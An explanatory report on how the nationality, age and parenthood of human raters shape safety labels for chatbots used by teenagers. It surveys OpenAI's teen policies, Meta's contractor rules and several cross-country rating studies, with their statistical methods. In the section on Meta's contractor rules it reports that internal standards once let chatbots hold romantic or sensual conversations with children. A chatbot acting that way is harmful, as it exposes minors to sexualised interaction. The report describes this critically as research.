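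None of this reporting is specifically about conversations with minors, although Google has let teenagers use the chatbot since 2023, when it was still called Bard.

Meta hires some of its raters through two platforms, Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier. Business Insider interviewed four of these contractors, and Smith (2025) summarises the interviews for Fortune in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. The article doesn't give the contractors' countries. The contractors said that users talked to Meta's chatbots as they would to friends or romantic partners, and sent selfies and explicit photos. They also said they saw real names and phone numbers more often than on similar projects for other companies. Meta said it intentionally limits the personal information contractors see, though it lets them see some for work on personalisation.

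This complicates using country-matched raters, who come from the same country as the users the response is meant for. Such a rater would probably understand the girl's family better than a foreigner, but is also more likely to know the family personally.

OpenAI has given more detail about its clinical experts than about its ordinary raters. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had recently helped with the company's mental health research. Some rated the safety of responses, while others wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's answers or gave general advice. OpenAI does not say how many of them rated responses or break the group down by country. The clinicians may live in fewer than 60 countries, since one person could have practised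 in several.

Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The post doesn't report whether clinicians from the same country agreed more often than clinicians from different ones, though OpenAI could check this if it knows where each clinician trained and works. The work was about users in general rather than teenagers. Another post, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, reports that feedback from more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 49 languages informs the chatbot's answers to health questions.

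### ChatGPT for Teens and its rules

OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens worldwide on 18 August 2026, with full availability in Australia due on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). This ChatGPT mode for users aged 13 to 17 switches on when they give their age or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The software uses signals such as the topics a user discusses, the time of day and the age of the account. OpenAI acknowledges that the software makes mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

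OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes prompts to take a break, homework reminders that steer pupils away from shortcuts, and controls for parents who link their account to their child's. Linked parents can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but these controls don't let them read the conversations, so they would still need the child's phone to do that.

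The chatbot's behaviour towards teenagers follows a set of Under-18 Principles. OpenAI added them in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the document in which it writes down how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
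- to treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults
- to be transparent by setting clear expectations

The principles call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic roleplay, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. By August 2026 OpenAI had also told the model not to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

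The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles, which OpenAI describes as grounded in developmental science. That field has relied mostly on WEIRD samples. If its research is wrong about what helps a 14-year-old in Dhaka, raters from any country could apply the principles faithfully and still reproduce the mistake.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card published twelve days before the launch, describes how the principles reach the model. OpenAI's safety policies set stricter limits for teenagers in several areas, including sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The company also trained the model on additional safety data, partly to stop it from presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. The card's section on training data mentions "human trainers" but does not give their countries or ages, or say whether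 they have children. The section on teenagers does not say who labelled the additional data, or whether AI judges labelled some of it.

The card also reports OpenAI's first dedicated tests of how its models treat under-18s. The company built the tests from difficult examples in real use and found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the earlier ones it compared them with. The scores measure how well replies follow OpenAI's own standards for teenagers, so a model could get a perfect score and still hurt a child in a way the standards do not cover.

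According to the card, when a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage contact with "parents, caregivers, teachers, counselors, or other trusted people". For the girl whose father went through her phone, "other trusted people" would include her aunt or grandmother, so the model is free to suggest one of them. But a rater who checked the reply against this list might look first for a teacher or a counsellor, and many schools don't have a counsellor.

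#### Policies for other developers

In March 2026 OpenAI released part of its thinking on teenagers for other companies to use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely downloadable model that classifies content according to a written policy. There are six:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
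- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI names two outside advisers, everyone.ai and Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families. They helped decide which content to cover and which edge cases to consider.

The classifier is an AI judge, and the policy is its guideline. With this kind of classifier, the raters' nationality may matter little except when people check its verdicts, but the nationality of the people who write the policy or advise on it could matter a good deal.

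OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt and translate them. A translation keeps the same definition of harm. A developer in Indonesia could change the definition, but would first need to know what to change, and OpenAI's announcement includes no research on teenagers there.

The advisers have both praised OpenAI's work and raised questions about it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media praised the March policies as a "safety floor". When ChatGPT for Teens launched five months later, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age, and how often its systems fail to send alerts when they should.

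Those alerts partly depend on people, because human moderators may review the conversations that software flags. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the campaigner Josh Golin asks how many people do this work and how long they spend on each review. Where they live may also matter, because a moderator's decision can lead to a father hearing about his daughter's conversation. That decision affects her more directly than a rater's verdict, which is one of thousands in a training set.

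### One list of harms for three regions

In November 2025, OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint in the United States, setting out how it thinks AI companies should treat minors. Versions for Japan and Europe followed in March and May 2026. All three list nearly the same harms, including suicide and self-harm, graphic sexual and violent content, dangerous behaviour and substances, and harmful ideas about the body. The Japanese version, OpenAI's *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users* (2026), puts its list under the heading "Global Policy", before a separate part addressed to Japan.

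The lists differ in a few words, some of which could change a label. The American and Japanese versions tell AI systems not to depict suicide or self-harm, while OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) tells them not to encourage it. A rater who took the lists literally would flag a plot summary of *Romeo and Juliet* under the American and Japanese versions but pass it under the European one, because the summary depicts suicide without encouraging it.

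OpenAI gives no reason to vary this rule by region. There might be a good one, since depictions of self-injury were among the types of content whose rankings differed most across the eight countries in Jiang and colleagues' survey. The summary in OpenAI's Japanese press release (OpenAI, 2026) uses both verbs, which suggests that nobody had thought hard about the difference.

The European rule on secrecy is also broader than the Japanese one. Under the European list, AI should not encourage teenagers to keep secrets from trusted adults. The Japanese list only forbids teaching minors to hide messages, symptoms or supplies connected with unsafe behaviour. Suppose the girl asks how she can keep seeing her friend without her father finding out. The European rule seems to forbid helping her, provided her father counts as a trusted adult. The Japanese rule forbids it only if the friendship is unsafe,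 so it seems to defer less to parents in this case.

Otherwise, the blueprints differ mostly in their legal and institutional setting. The European blueprint refers to data protection law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and to a partnership with Telefono Azzurro, an Italian child-safety hotline. But its example of a dangerous stunt is the Tide Pod challenge, named after an American detergent. The Japanese blueprint cites a survey in which about 60% of high school students had used generative AI, and includes promises to comply with Japanese law and take Japanese users' opinions seriously. The risks it describes, such as misinformation and psychological effects, would apply to teenagers anywhere.

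The European blueprint's section on manipulation comes closest to a regional change in the definition. It calls for regulators to prohibit designs that foster emotional overreliance in minors or mislead them into thinking a chatbot is a friend, a romantic partner or a conscious being. But three months later, OpenAI included similar rules in a product for teenagers worldwide.

OpenAI may be right to use one list. The eight publics in the Facebook survey agreed that the worst material involving children was very serious, and relaxing the rules where local opinion is more tolerant could leave some children less protected. But the blueprints include no test of whether the list fits each region. They are written for policymakers, and raters may never see them.

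### What Meta told its contractors

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train the company's AI. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Global News' version of the story, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

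Meta's standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but they allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to describe a child as attractive. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages allowing this erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them and declined to give Reuters the revised document.

A narrow rater pool does not explain this well. The rules came from an American company and caused outrage in America, so they did not impose one region's ordinary sense of harm on another. Contractors who followed them would have had to approve such a reply wherever they lived and whatever they thought of it. According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal ones, which would have made it easier for contractors to approve replies they disliked. The story does not show how contractors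 applied these passages.

Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarises newer guidelines for Meta's contractors that Business Insider later obtained. The guidelines forbid romantic roleplay when the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. The chatbot may discuss abuse but may not enable or encourage it, and it must not advise minors about potentially romantic or intimate physical contact.

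The last rule leaves some room for a rater's culture to affect the label. A kiss on the cheek is an ordinary greeting in Buenos Aires but not in Seoul, and a 15-year-old exchange student might ask a chatbot what to do. Raters in the two cities could apply the rule in good faith and label the student's question differently.

### What is public about each product

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, was popular with teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the characters. The table compares what is known about its raters and those of the other three companies.

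| Product | Raters' country | Age | Parenthood | Training and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | Not given for the "human trainers"; clinicians who advise on mental health have practised in 60 countries | Not given | Not given | Under-18 Principles and teen safety policies guide the model; what raters receive is not stated |
| Gemini | Mostly the United States at GlobalLogic; unknown for other contractors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for content involving minors |
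| Meta AI | Not given in the press reports | Not given | Not given | Written standards with rules on minors, partly known through the press |
| Character.AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Google or Character.AI may have published some of the details described here as unknown. A survey discussed below found eight datasets that do report their raters' geography and demographics.

Companies seem to have paid too little attention to the column on parenthood. A 22-year-old graduate without children and a mother of three teenagers may disagree about the girl's conversation even if they live on the same street. Outside researchers have taken parenthood into account. CAREBench, a test of how chatbots respond to young people, recruited a panel of parents.

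The gaps in the table don't show whether a rater pool is Western or diverse. OpenAI is based in the United States, but most of InstructGPT's raters were not American. A company can also have raters in 60 countries while two of those countries produce most of its labels. To settle the question for a youth-facing chatbot, its developer would need to publish the number of labels from each country, counted separately for conversations with minors, and the guideline the raters used.

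## Experiments that show the same content to raters from different countries

The psychological findings suggest that raters in different countries will sometimes disagree. Researchers have tested this by showing them the same chatbot conversations, hateful posts and AI-generated images and comparing their labels. A rater's country usually makes a statistically detectable difference, but it is small compared with how much people in the same country disagree.

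### Eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues searched for datasets that could answer the question. They followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched the papers of nine major conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety". This produced 1,062 candidate records, of which only eight reported both where the raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender. Many of these search results may not be safety datasets, so the figures don't show that fewer than 1% of safety datasets record geography.

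Two of the eight studies are about chatbots. In DICES-990, people in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. In PRISM, people born in 69 countries talked to chatbots and rated their own conversations. D3, CREHate and NLPositionality use offensive or hateful text, and DIVE and CulturalFrames use AI-generated images. The last is Jiang and colleagues' survey of harmful posts. The raters also judged different things. In CulturalFrames, for example, they said whether an image was stereotypical, and Saakyan and colleagues then treated their answers as judgements of harm.

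Only DICES-990, D3, CREHate and the survey were designed to collect a balanced set of ratings of the same items from each country. Each PRISM rater judged a conversation nobody else saw, and CulturalFrames gave raters from each culture their own set of images. Differences between countries in those two datasets could therefore come from the content.

### Placing raters on a map of values

Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and a say in public decisions.

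A cultural zone is a group of countries with similar answers, even if they are in different parts of the world. The "Latin America" zone, for example, includes the Philippines. The midpoints of the two axes divide the map into four cultural quadrants. The United States is in the secular, self-expression quadrant, and India is in the traditional, survival one. At most, the map predicts that raters from traditional countries will side more often with the father who went through his 14-year-old daughter's phone.

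The map gives everyone in a country the same position, so Haidt's students in Philadelphia and their poorer neighbours would share one. Saakyan and colleagues accept that using countries to represent cultures is an oversimplification, but call it a practical starting point.

Researchers also had to decide which country to use for raters who had moved. In PRISM, country of birth predicted ratings slightly better than country of residence. In DIVE, country of birth predicted ratings but nationality did not. Nationality can also be unreliable because a worker with two passports may report whichever one brings better pay. The survey of InstructGPT's raters recorded nationality.

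### The model, term by term

Some raters are strict wherever they live, and some posts look bad to everyone. To separate these effects from culture, Saakyan and colleagues used a multilevel model, a regression that estimates them together. Its simplest version is

y_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

Here y_ij is the score that rater i gives item j, and a higher score means more harmful. β₀ is the overall average. The term u_i is how much stricter rater i is than average, and v_j is how much more harmful than average item j seems to raters overall. The remainder, ε_ij, includes any reaction specific to rater i and item j.

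The model assumes that the values of u_i follow a bell curve centered on zero, and it estimates the curve's variance. This rater variance measures how much raters differ in strictness. The items have a separate variance.

A second version adds what the researchers know about each rater:

y_ij = β₀ + β_E·E_i + β_A·A_i + β_G·G_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

E_i, A_i and G_i record the rater's ethnicity, age group and gender, and the matching β terms add a fixed amount for each group. The version that matters most here also includes β_C·C_i, a fixed amount for the rater's cultural zone. If raters from one zone share some of their strictness, β_C captures that part instead of u_i, and the rater variance shrinks. For yes-or-no labels, the right-hand side (without ε_ij) gives the log-odds that a rater says "unsafe".

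A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether adding the zone improved the fit more than chance would. CREHate, for example, used raters from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. With demographics alone, the model's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the ratings, was −19,501.37. Adding the zone raised it to −19,497.81. Twice the increase is 7.12, and a value that large would occur in fewer than 1% of samples if the zone made no difference. Yet the rater variance fell only from about 0.50 to 0.49.

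The table shows how much rater variance fell in each dataset when Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zone to a model that already included demographics.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Same items in each country | Fall in rater variance | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | Yes | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4,309 | Yes | 4.8% | Yes |
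| Survey by Jiang and colleagues | Types of harmful post | 1,416 | Yes | 3.2% | Yes |
| CREHate | Hateful posts | 1,039 | Yes | 1.1% | Yes |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | 379 | No | 18.5% | Yes |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | No | 1.1% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hateful text | 505 | Not balanced | 2.1% | No |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | Not balanced | None | No |

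Adding the zone to the model improved its fit in six of the eight datasets, including all four that balanced ratings of the same items across countries. It probably failed in NLPositionality because 97% of the raters belonged to a single zone, and in DIVE because the raters, though born in 50 countries, all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The birthplace of DIVE's raters predicted their ratings on its own but added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender. A company that hires immigrants in California to represent the countries they left may therefore gain less than it expects.

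Rater variance fell by an average of 4.64% across the eight datasets. The 18.5% fall in CulturalFrames raises that average, and the median is only 2.7%. CulturalFrames showed raters from each culture different images, so its larger fall could mean that raters in some places are stricter, or that the image models portray some places worse.

### Why a detectable effect can be so small

The test checks whether average strictness differs between zones, and averages over hundreds of people are precise. The percentage measures how well a person's zone predicts their strictness, and it stays small if people within each zone vary a lot.

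In DICES-990, the average Indian rater was stricter than the average American rater by 1.05 on the log-odds scale. A difference of d between two groups of equal size adds d²/4, or about 0.28 here, to the variance between raters. The total variance between raters was 3.57, so country accounts for roughly 8% of it, close to the model's estimate of 7.6% before demographics are included.

If you picked one Indian and one American rater at random, the Indian would be the stricter of the two about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries didn't differ. So a company that hired one Indian rater to represent India would often get someone more lenient than a randomly chosen American rater. If it replaced a large American pool with a large Indian one, the individual differences would largely average out, but the gap between the countries would remain.

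### Conversations rated in the United States and India

The model for DICES-990 used 306 conversations that experts had also graded for degree of harm. In the model, a typical American rater has an 11% chance of rating a conversation "unsafe" when the experts called it benign, and a typical Indian rater has a 27% chance. For a moderately harmful conversation, the chances are 26% and 50%.

The raters in both countries also disagreed with the experts. A typical American rater had a 30% chance of flagging a conversation whose harm the experts called extreme, barely higher than the 28% chance for one whose harm they called debatable.

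The raters in India were all in one ethnic category, Asian, which complicates the comparison. When the model separates country from ethnicity, largely by comparing them with Asian raters in the United States, the estimated gap grows to 1.80, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 3.03. This is good evidence that the raters in India were stricter, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated which way the majority in each country leaned on each of the 990 conversations. The American majority leaned towards "unsafe" for 127 and the Indian majority for 223. A developer testing a chatbot with these labels would therefore report a much higher rate of unsafe replies with Indian raters than with American raters, for the same replies.

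### Which zones are stricter

The direction of the difference depends on the dataset. In D3, raters from the English-speaking zone gave texts an average offensiveness score of 0.89. Raters from the African-Islamic and Latin American zones scored them about 0.3 higher, and raters from South Asia and Protestant Europe about 0.15 higher, while raters from the Confucian zone, which covers much of East Asia, scored them 0.19 lower. In PRISM, by contrast, people born in the Confucian zone judged their conversations about 7 points less safe, on a 100-point scale, than people born in English-speaking countries did.

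Saakyan and colleagues compared how strict countries were overall, which the original analysis of the survey of harmful posts could not do, by using participants' ratings of how upsetting each type of content was. On a scale from 0 to 4, the American average was 2.73, and the averages for the other three zones were 0.31 to 0.42 higher.

These figures are consistent with raters from English-speaking countries being fairly lenient, but East Asian raters were even more lenient in D3, and Protestant Europeans were stricter than English speakers in both D3 and PRISM. Comparing "the West" with everyone else would hide these differences.

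The effect of gender also varied by zone in D3, the one dataset that balanced age and gender within each zone. Women's ratings were 0.26 higher than men's in the English-speaking zone and 0.28 lower in the Confucian zone. So a company that recruited a balanced group of men and women in Texas could not assume that the gender difference it found there would hold in Seoul.

Grouping countries can also hide differences. The map puts Singapore and South Africa in the same zone, which on its own did not predict ratings in CREHate. But the two countries lie in different quadrants. When Saakyan and colleagues used quadrants instead, raters from the secular, survival quadrant (almost certainly the Singaporeans, since all of them had the same ethnicity) were stricter than raters from Australia, Britain and the United States. The South Africans were about as strict as raters from those three countries,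 so averaging them with the Singaporeans had nearly cancelled the difference.

### Moral concerns as a middle step

Davani, Díaz and colleagues, who built D3, tested whether moral values could explain why ratings differ between countries. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), they asked people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of short texts and to complete the moral foundations questionnaire. This let them compare questionnaire scores with labels, which the values research had not done.

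A mediation analysis split the link between region and rating into two steps: how much people's moral concerns differ between regions, and how strongly a concern predicts ratings among people from the same region. If both are substantial, the concern may explain part of the regional difference in ratings. Two of the concerns, care and purity, did so.

These results offer some support to both sides of the old argument over harm. Care is about suffering, so its role fits Turiel's view. Purity is closer to Shweder's ethics of divinity, and its role suggests that some raters call a text offensive without having an injury in mind. Psychologists who doubt that purity is a real category would instead read its role as a sign of what people in some regions count as harm.

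Mediation analysis can't establish that the values cause the ratings. The same people supplied both, and people who favor the high end of a scale will tend to use it both for "I care about suffering" and for "this text is offensive". If that habit is more common in some countries, it would produce much the same pattern even if the values had no effect on the ratings. Here too, a Hungarian's 30 might mean the same as an American's 50.

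Davani and colleagues also point out that crowd workers come disproportionately from the Global South. In their data, raters from the zones that cover much of the Global South gave higher offensiveness scores than raters from English-speaking countries. A pool of such workers may therefore label more content offensive than American users would, the opposite of the usual worry about Western raters.

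### Items that only one group calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues devised a sensitivity score to find the replies raters would disagree about, which an average difference in strictness doesn't show. They call a reply culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe while the others judged it safe. A company that left that quadrant out of its rater pool would label the reply safe.

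For each item they count the ratings from a quadrant, n, and the ratings that say "unsafe", k. They don't use the raw fraction k/n, because 3 out of 3 is weaker evidence than 30 out of 30. They suppose instead that a share θ of all possible raters in that quadrant would call the item unsafe. Before any votes come in, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the votes, θ follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the quantity they want is

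H = P(θ > 0.5),

the probability that a majority in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. There is an easy way to calculate it. H equals the chance of getting at most k heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

One of their examples from D3 is an angry comment about how long the Roman Catholic Church is taking to "wise up". None of the 8 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant objected to it, so H is 0.002, the chance of no heads in 9 coin tosses (1 in 512). All 5 raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant objected, so H is 0.984, the chance of at most 5 heads in 6 tosses (63 in 64).

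A quadrant's score S is its own H multiplied by the (1 − H) of every other quadrant with enough raters. In this example, S is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98. Saakyan and colleagues flag an item when S is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

The score is lower when there are fewer votes. With three raters in each of two quadrants, a split of three votes against none gives 0.88, and a split of two against one gives 0.47, just below the level that triggers a flag. Saakyan and colleagues accept only groups of at least three raters, and they reject any group made up entirely of one gender or age bracket.

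The table shows how many items each quadrant alone would call unsafe, and the share of items flagged at two cut-offs.

| Dataset | Secular, self-expression | Secular, survival | Traditional, survival | Traditional, self-expression | S above 0.5 | S above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 23 | No raters | 107 | No raters | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| DIVE | 27 | 9 | 85 | 2 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| D3 | 126 | 12 | 289 | 58 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
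| CREHate | 33 | 92 | No raters | 49 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Survey by Jiang and colleagues | 0 | No raters | 2 | 0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The average, including NLPositionality, where only nine items had enough raters, is about 10% at the lower cut-off and 3% at the higher one. The result also depends on what counts as an "unsafe" vote. On scales with several steps, Saakyan and colleagues counted any answer above "completely safe" as unsafe. That rule would have made every item in the survey of harmful posts unsafe, so for that survey they counted only the top two of the five answers.

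They describe the 10% as a false negative rate, but it is a share of all the items in a dataset. The share of unsafe items that a narrow pool of raters would miss can be much higher. In DICES-990, Indian raters leaned towards "unsafe" for 223 conversations, and American raters would have passed 107 of them. If the Indian verdicts are correct, the American raters would have missed nearly half of the unsafe conversations.

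### How many flags chance would produce

With small groups, chance alone can flag an item as culturally sensitive. If opinion of a reply is evenly divided in each of two quadrants, the votes of three raters from each can fall in 64 equally likely ways. S is above 0.5 in 14 of them, so chance would flag 22% of such items.

The figure drops to 11% if each rater has a 20% chance of voting "unsafe", and to 6% if there are three evenly divided quadrants instead of two. At the higher cut-off of 0.7, only the two unanimous splits out of the 64, or 3%, would be flagged. The published averages are also about 10% and 3%. The match is partly a coincidence, since most of the real groups were larger than three, but it shows why the rates should be compared with chance.

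Larger groups solve the problem for most items but not for evenly divided ones, where the side of half each group lands on is a matter of chance however many people vote. The share of these items that get a flag rises towards 31% as the groups grow. A dataset full of borderline replies would therefore produce many flags even if every country had the same views.

Saakyan and colleagues show in their appendix how the rate falls as the cut-offs rise, but not what the rate would be if culture had no effect. They warn on the project's website that each item has few ratings from each quadrant. Someone with the data could shuffle the raters' quadrants at random, leave their votes unchanged, and count the flags again. Repeating this many times would show how many flags to expect by chance.

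Luck does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, two groups of similar size should each be the lone objector about equally often, but in DICES-990 the Indian raters were the lone objectors to 107 conversations and the Americans to 23. DICES-990 also has about 52 ratings per item, more than any other dataset except the survey of harmful posts. It keeps the largest share of its flags at the higher cut-off, more than half, compared with about a third in D3 and a quarter in CREHate. So the 13% in DICES-990 is probably mostly real, and the rates for D3 and CREHate are less certain.

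### Stricter about everything, or about different things

The lopsided count in DICES-990 could also arise if Indian raters were slightly stricter about everything and had no special objection to those 107 conversations. They would then narrowly fail the conversations that Americans narrowly passed, whatever the topic.

The multilevel model can't separate these explanations. Its zone term adds the same amount to every item, so it measures overall strictness. Showing that two zones object to different things would require another term that lets the effect of zone vary by item.

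The distinction matters for training because raters who are just stricter about everything would give different safety labels but the same preference data. We can therefore learn a lot about labels from the multilevel model, but very little about preferences.

Some items suggest that raters in different countries object to different things. One post in CREHate congratulates Uganda for fighting homosexuality. In the quadrant that contains Australia, Britain and the United States, 11 of 15 raters called it hateful. In the quadrant that is almost certainly Singapore's, only 1 of 5 did. Raters there were stricter overall, which would make them more likely to call the post hateful, so strictness can't explain the difference. Five raters are too few to support a conclusion about Singapore.

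In *DiaSafety-CC*, Ajayi (2025) studied which kinds of content raters disagree about. People from Nigeria and India labelled dialogues and gave reasons for their labels. The labels conflicted most for biased opinions and for "unauthorized expertise", the dataset's term for cases such as a chatbot giving medical advice. Raters were also more sensitive to remarks about a group than about an individual. The finding about expertise is more relevant for young users, because teenagers ask chatbots for advice, and someone who thinks a doctor or an aunt should answer will object even to good advice.

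### The prompt and the person

Differences between raters could still matter little if the label depends mostly on the content. In PluriHarms (2026), a benchmark of how people judge harmful prompts, Li, Mire and colleagues found that features of the prompt explained more of the variation in ratings than traits of the rater did.

The variances that Saakyan and colleagues report suggest that the relative influence of content and rater depends on the material. In CREHate, the variance between posts is about eight times the variance between raters. In D3, the two are about equal. In DICES-990, after allowing for the experts' grades, the variance between raters is more than twice the variance between conversations. This may be because nearly everyone recognises a slur, while opinions about a chatbot's remark depend more on how cautious the reader is.

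The girl's conversation is more like the ones in DICES-990 than like a hateful post, so who rates the reply could matter a lot, though nationality would be only a small part of that. In DICES-990, ethnicity, age and gender together accounted for about 7% of the differences in strictness between raters, and country accounted for a similar share. The recorded traits left most of the differences unexplained.

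### What became of the predictions

The rater experiments support one of the predictions from psychology fairly well. The comparison of Hungarian and American views of risk suggested that raters from different countries would differ in how many replies they call unsafe, and they do. It also suggested that they would differ less about which of two replies is better, but nobody has tested this. *Many Labs 2* gave reason to expect small national differences, and most of the differences in these datasets are small.

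The survey of harmful posts predicted that people would agree about the best and worst content and disagree about the content in between. Ajayi's result is consistent with that, since reasonable people differ about biased opinions and unqualified advice. A proper test would compare the gap between countries across kinds of content.

These experiments provide the least evidence about class, which mattered more than country among the adults Haidt and colleagues interviewed. Only D3 recorded socio-economic status, and Saakyan and colleagues controlled for neither status nor education. If the Indian raters in DICES-990 had more or less schooling than the Americans, that difference may explain some of the gap between the countries.

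The prediction that raters would differ less if asked only whether a reply would hurt the user also remains open. Saakyan and colleagues do not report comparing raters with and without a detailed guideline, so the gaps they measured may be larger or smaller than those among a company's own raters.

### No dataset about minors

None of the eight datasets is about chatbots talking to children. The closest is the survey of harmful posts, which asked adults about content such as child exploitation. Saakyan and colleagues removed raters under 11 from NLPositionality and grouped the rest by generation, so the 374 raters in the youngest group may include teenagers. They did not analyse teenagers separately.

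We therefore don't know whether the gap between American and Indian raters would grow or shrink if the user were a child. It could shrink, because Americans who let an adult hear a risky remark might not let a 14-year-old hear it. It could also grow, because the two groups might disagree about what a child's parents are entitled to decide. Researchers could find out cheaply by showing the DICES-990 conversations to new raters in both countries and telling half of each group that the user is 14.

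## Studies in which parents, clinicians and young people judge the responses

The comparisons between countries grouped raters by where they came from, and sometimes by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not have shown whether a parent, a psychologist and a teenager from the same neighborhood disagree about the girl's conversation more than two people from different continents do. Several research teams have recently asked people in these roles to judge what chatbots tell young users. None compared the same roles in different countries, so their results mostly show how much people disagree within one role.

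### A panel of thirty parents

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to early signs of danger to children. Its 500 prompts fall into twelve categories. In four, the user is a child, who may be grieving for a chatbot whose personality has changed or using one as a therapist. In the other eight, somebody wants help to exploit a child, for example by posing as a trusted adult. Language models wrote the prompts. A licensed clinical psychologist checked the clinical ones for realism, and a practitioner at a children's advocacy centre checked those about grooming.

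The raters were thirty parents, some familiar with AI and some not. They first gave each reply a safety label, acceptable or unacceptable, using their judgement as parents rather than a written policy. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt and recorded which they preferred, or a tie. The psychologist worked alone on the clinical categories, so we can't tell how often a second psychologist would have agreed.

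To measure agreement between parents, the researchers had a second parent rate the replies to 30 of the prompts. The two parents' verdicts matched 78% of the time. Parents also gave different preference labels for 35 of 120 pairs of replies (29.2%). They preferred opposite replies in 21 of those pairs, and only one parent called a tie in the other 14.

#### Agreement beyond chance

Two parents who accept most replies will often agree even if neither has read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

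κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two parents judge the same 20 replies, and each accepts 14 and rejects 6. They both accept 12 and both reject 4, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 16/20, or 0.80. By chance they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the replies and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so their expected agreement (p_e) is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The parents in CAREBench had almost the same kappa, 0.525, which means their agreement beyond chance was about half of the maximum possible.

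Now suppose that each parent accepts 18 replies and rejects 2, but they never reject the same one. They still agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Chance alone would give 82%, so kappa falls to −0.11. Percentage agreement alone is a poor measure for safety labels because it can be high even when the parents don't agree on a single unsafe reply.

#### What the parents disagreed about

One of the published disagreements concerns a young user who believes that a chatbot loves them and that an update has trapped its real self. Replies from two models both denied this and urged the user to contact real people. One parent accepted the first reply and rejected the second, and the other parent did the reverse. If these were the same two parents both times, as seems likely, they differed in what they wanted from a reply rather than in how strict they were.

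The appendix on the parents includes their instructions and the warnings they received about distressing material, but not the country they live in. The benchmark is only in English, and an American organisation accredits the advocacy centre, so the panel may well be American.

The parents' labels also affect how replies they never read are scored. Three language models score the whole benchmark, and each gets four similar replies with human labels before it scores a new one. The researchers chose each model's weight and the cut-off for "unacceptable" to match human labels as closely as possible. The panel of models agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with one another (κ = 0.55). The share of replies it judged unacceptable ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. Labels from parents in another country might have led to a different cut-off.

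### Whether refusing is safe

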